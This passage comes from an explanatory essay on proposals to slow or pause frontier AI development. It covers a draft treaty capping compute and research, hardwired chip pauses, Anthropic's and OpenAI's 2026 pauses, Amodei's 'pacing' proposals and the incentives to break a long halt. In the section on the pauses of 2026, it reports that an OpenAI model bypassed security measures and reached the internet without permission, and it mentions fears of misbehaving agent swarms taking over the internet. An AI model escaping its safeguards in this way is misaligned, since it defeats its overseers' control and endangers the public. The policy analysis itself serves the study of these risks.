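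### Why ban the research too?

Scher and colleagues call limits on research "normally a bad idea" but defend them here because a cap on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about four years a training run at the $10^{24}$ cap would match one that takes $10^{26}$ today. Stretching those four years to twenty would mean holding efficiency gains to about 26 per cent a year. A single discovery can also weaken the cap suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress. A method unlike today's neural networks might need few chips from the start.

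The treaty would forbid research that advances general AI or undermines verification, but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Developers of medium-sized models might have to use methods from an approved list, so inspectors would not have to judge every new idea.

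The definition premise directly challenges this part of the draft. The restriction is meant to be narrow, but the draft says it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A better way to train a weather model may also improve language models, and Goertzel and Pitt's hedge-fund programmer might find it by accident. An approved list helps regulate training runs, which use chips, but not a mathematician's work on paper. In 1979 the American government got a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when a newspaper published similar material. Nuclear weapons design was a far smaller field than machine learning is now, and it had fewer legitimate uses.

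Critics also ask why the world shouldn't wait until AI is plainly dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which model will be the dangerous one. They add that once it exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and would have many more chips to find. Another objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to try. They do not claim to know that a pause must last decades, but they want a treaty that could last that long, because leaders can shorten it more easily than extend it.

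Surveillance of chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. The drafters accept this but think the alternative is worse. They argue that whoever controls the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps no more than ten people, could hold unprecedented power. Their argument depends on superintelligence being likely fairly soon. If it isn't, the treaty would create surveillance powers to prevent a distant danger.

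Keeping the chips is also risky, because a country that quit the treaty could start training at once. One proposed remedy is a "hardwired pause", which its designers describe in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would switch from chips that can train models to chips that can only run approved ones, some with the model's weights built into the circuits. As these came into use, the coalition would retire the old chips. The designers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their plan is close to what Berglas wanted in 2008, except that computers could keep getting faster at running approved models.

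Scher and colleagues concede that the main obstacle is political. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others comply, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

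### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Miller had expected companies to reason this way.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the same companies began to pause some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an OpenAI model bypassed security measures and reached the internet without permission, and the company paused training and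 evaluation of its most capable models.

In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had given the idea of a slowdown a name, which Amodei took up in his September essay. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting training. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but noted that some forms of coordination would need the government's help for legal reasons. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law.

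President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. 凤凰网's *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026) suggests that the Democrats' election victory makes safety legislation more likely, though Trump can still veto a bill. Of the proposals in Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to a legal cap on training.

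On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own, delaying the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei stressed no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue, and the delay may grow if the improvements fall short, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

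In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a general halt, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Yet he accepts part of the single-defector premise. In the essay summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that the rules have to be compulsory because one company that ignores them could endanger the public. He would block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety, and prefers this to a cap on compute, but he has not proposed values for the thresholds.

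### A speed limit for self-improvement

Amodei's most original proposal is a form of fine-grained relinquishment. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, though safety work could continue. The wait is meant to keep people involved as AI takes over more of AI research. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

If a company normally takes $c$ days to get from one model to the next, and loses all progress during a wait of $w$ days, it keeps this fraction of its speed:

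$$\frac{c}{c+w}.$$

| Days between models | After a 14-day wait | After a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 67% |
| 30 | 68% | 25% |

The company would lose less in practice, because its staff could keep working with the previous model. But the rule is useful because it would slow development only slightly while people do most of the work, and much more if AI systems begin to replace one another every few weeks. Whoever enforced it would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, often within the same team, and decide which models are new enough for the wait to apply.

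On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better), along with other tests.

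Perplexity is harder to manipulate through prompting than an exam score, but regulators could compare two models only if both predicted the same text and split it into tokens in similar ways. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Goertzel and Pitt would recognise this difficulty, though OpenAI needs only a rough scale, not a definition of general intelligence.

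### From six weeks to five years

The pauses count against the bleakest version of the rivalry premise, in which no company ever gives up ground. StanislavKrym, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could use up an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over China. OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reported. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose about 7 per cent that day, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to 凤凰网, though other company news may explain the rise.

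Each company chose what to stop and can decide when to start again. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A coordinated slowdown would need some way to check this. Neither company has yet had to hold back for long while a competitor overtook it.

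The value of these pauses depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would end the pause and resume research as slowly as the lead allowed.

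A long halt is also harder to keep than a short one, because the reward for breaking it grows. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After a six-week pause, a developer who resumes can get about 18 per cent more out of the same budget than before. After five years, the figure is

$$2^{5/2.1}\times 3^5 \approx 1{,}270\ \text{times}.$$

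The first country or company to break a five-year halt could jump a long way ahead almost at once, and everyone else would know it. The draft treaty's limits on research and hidden chips are meant to keep that jump small. No government has tried such limits on AI research. The closest thing to a trial is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies only to Anthropic and which it can drop at any time.
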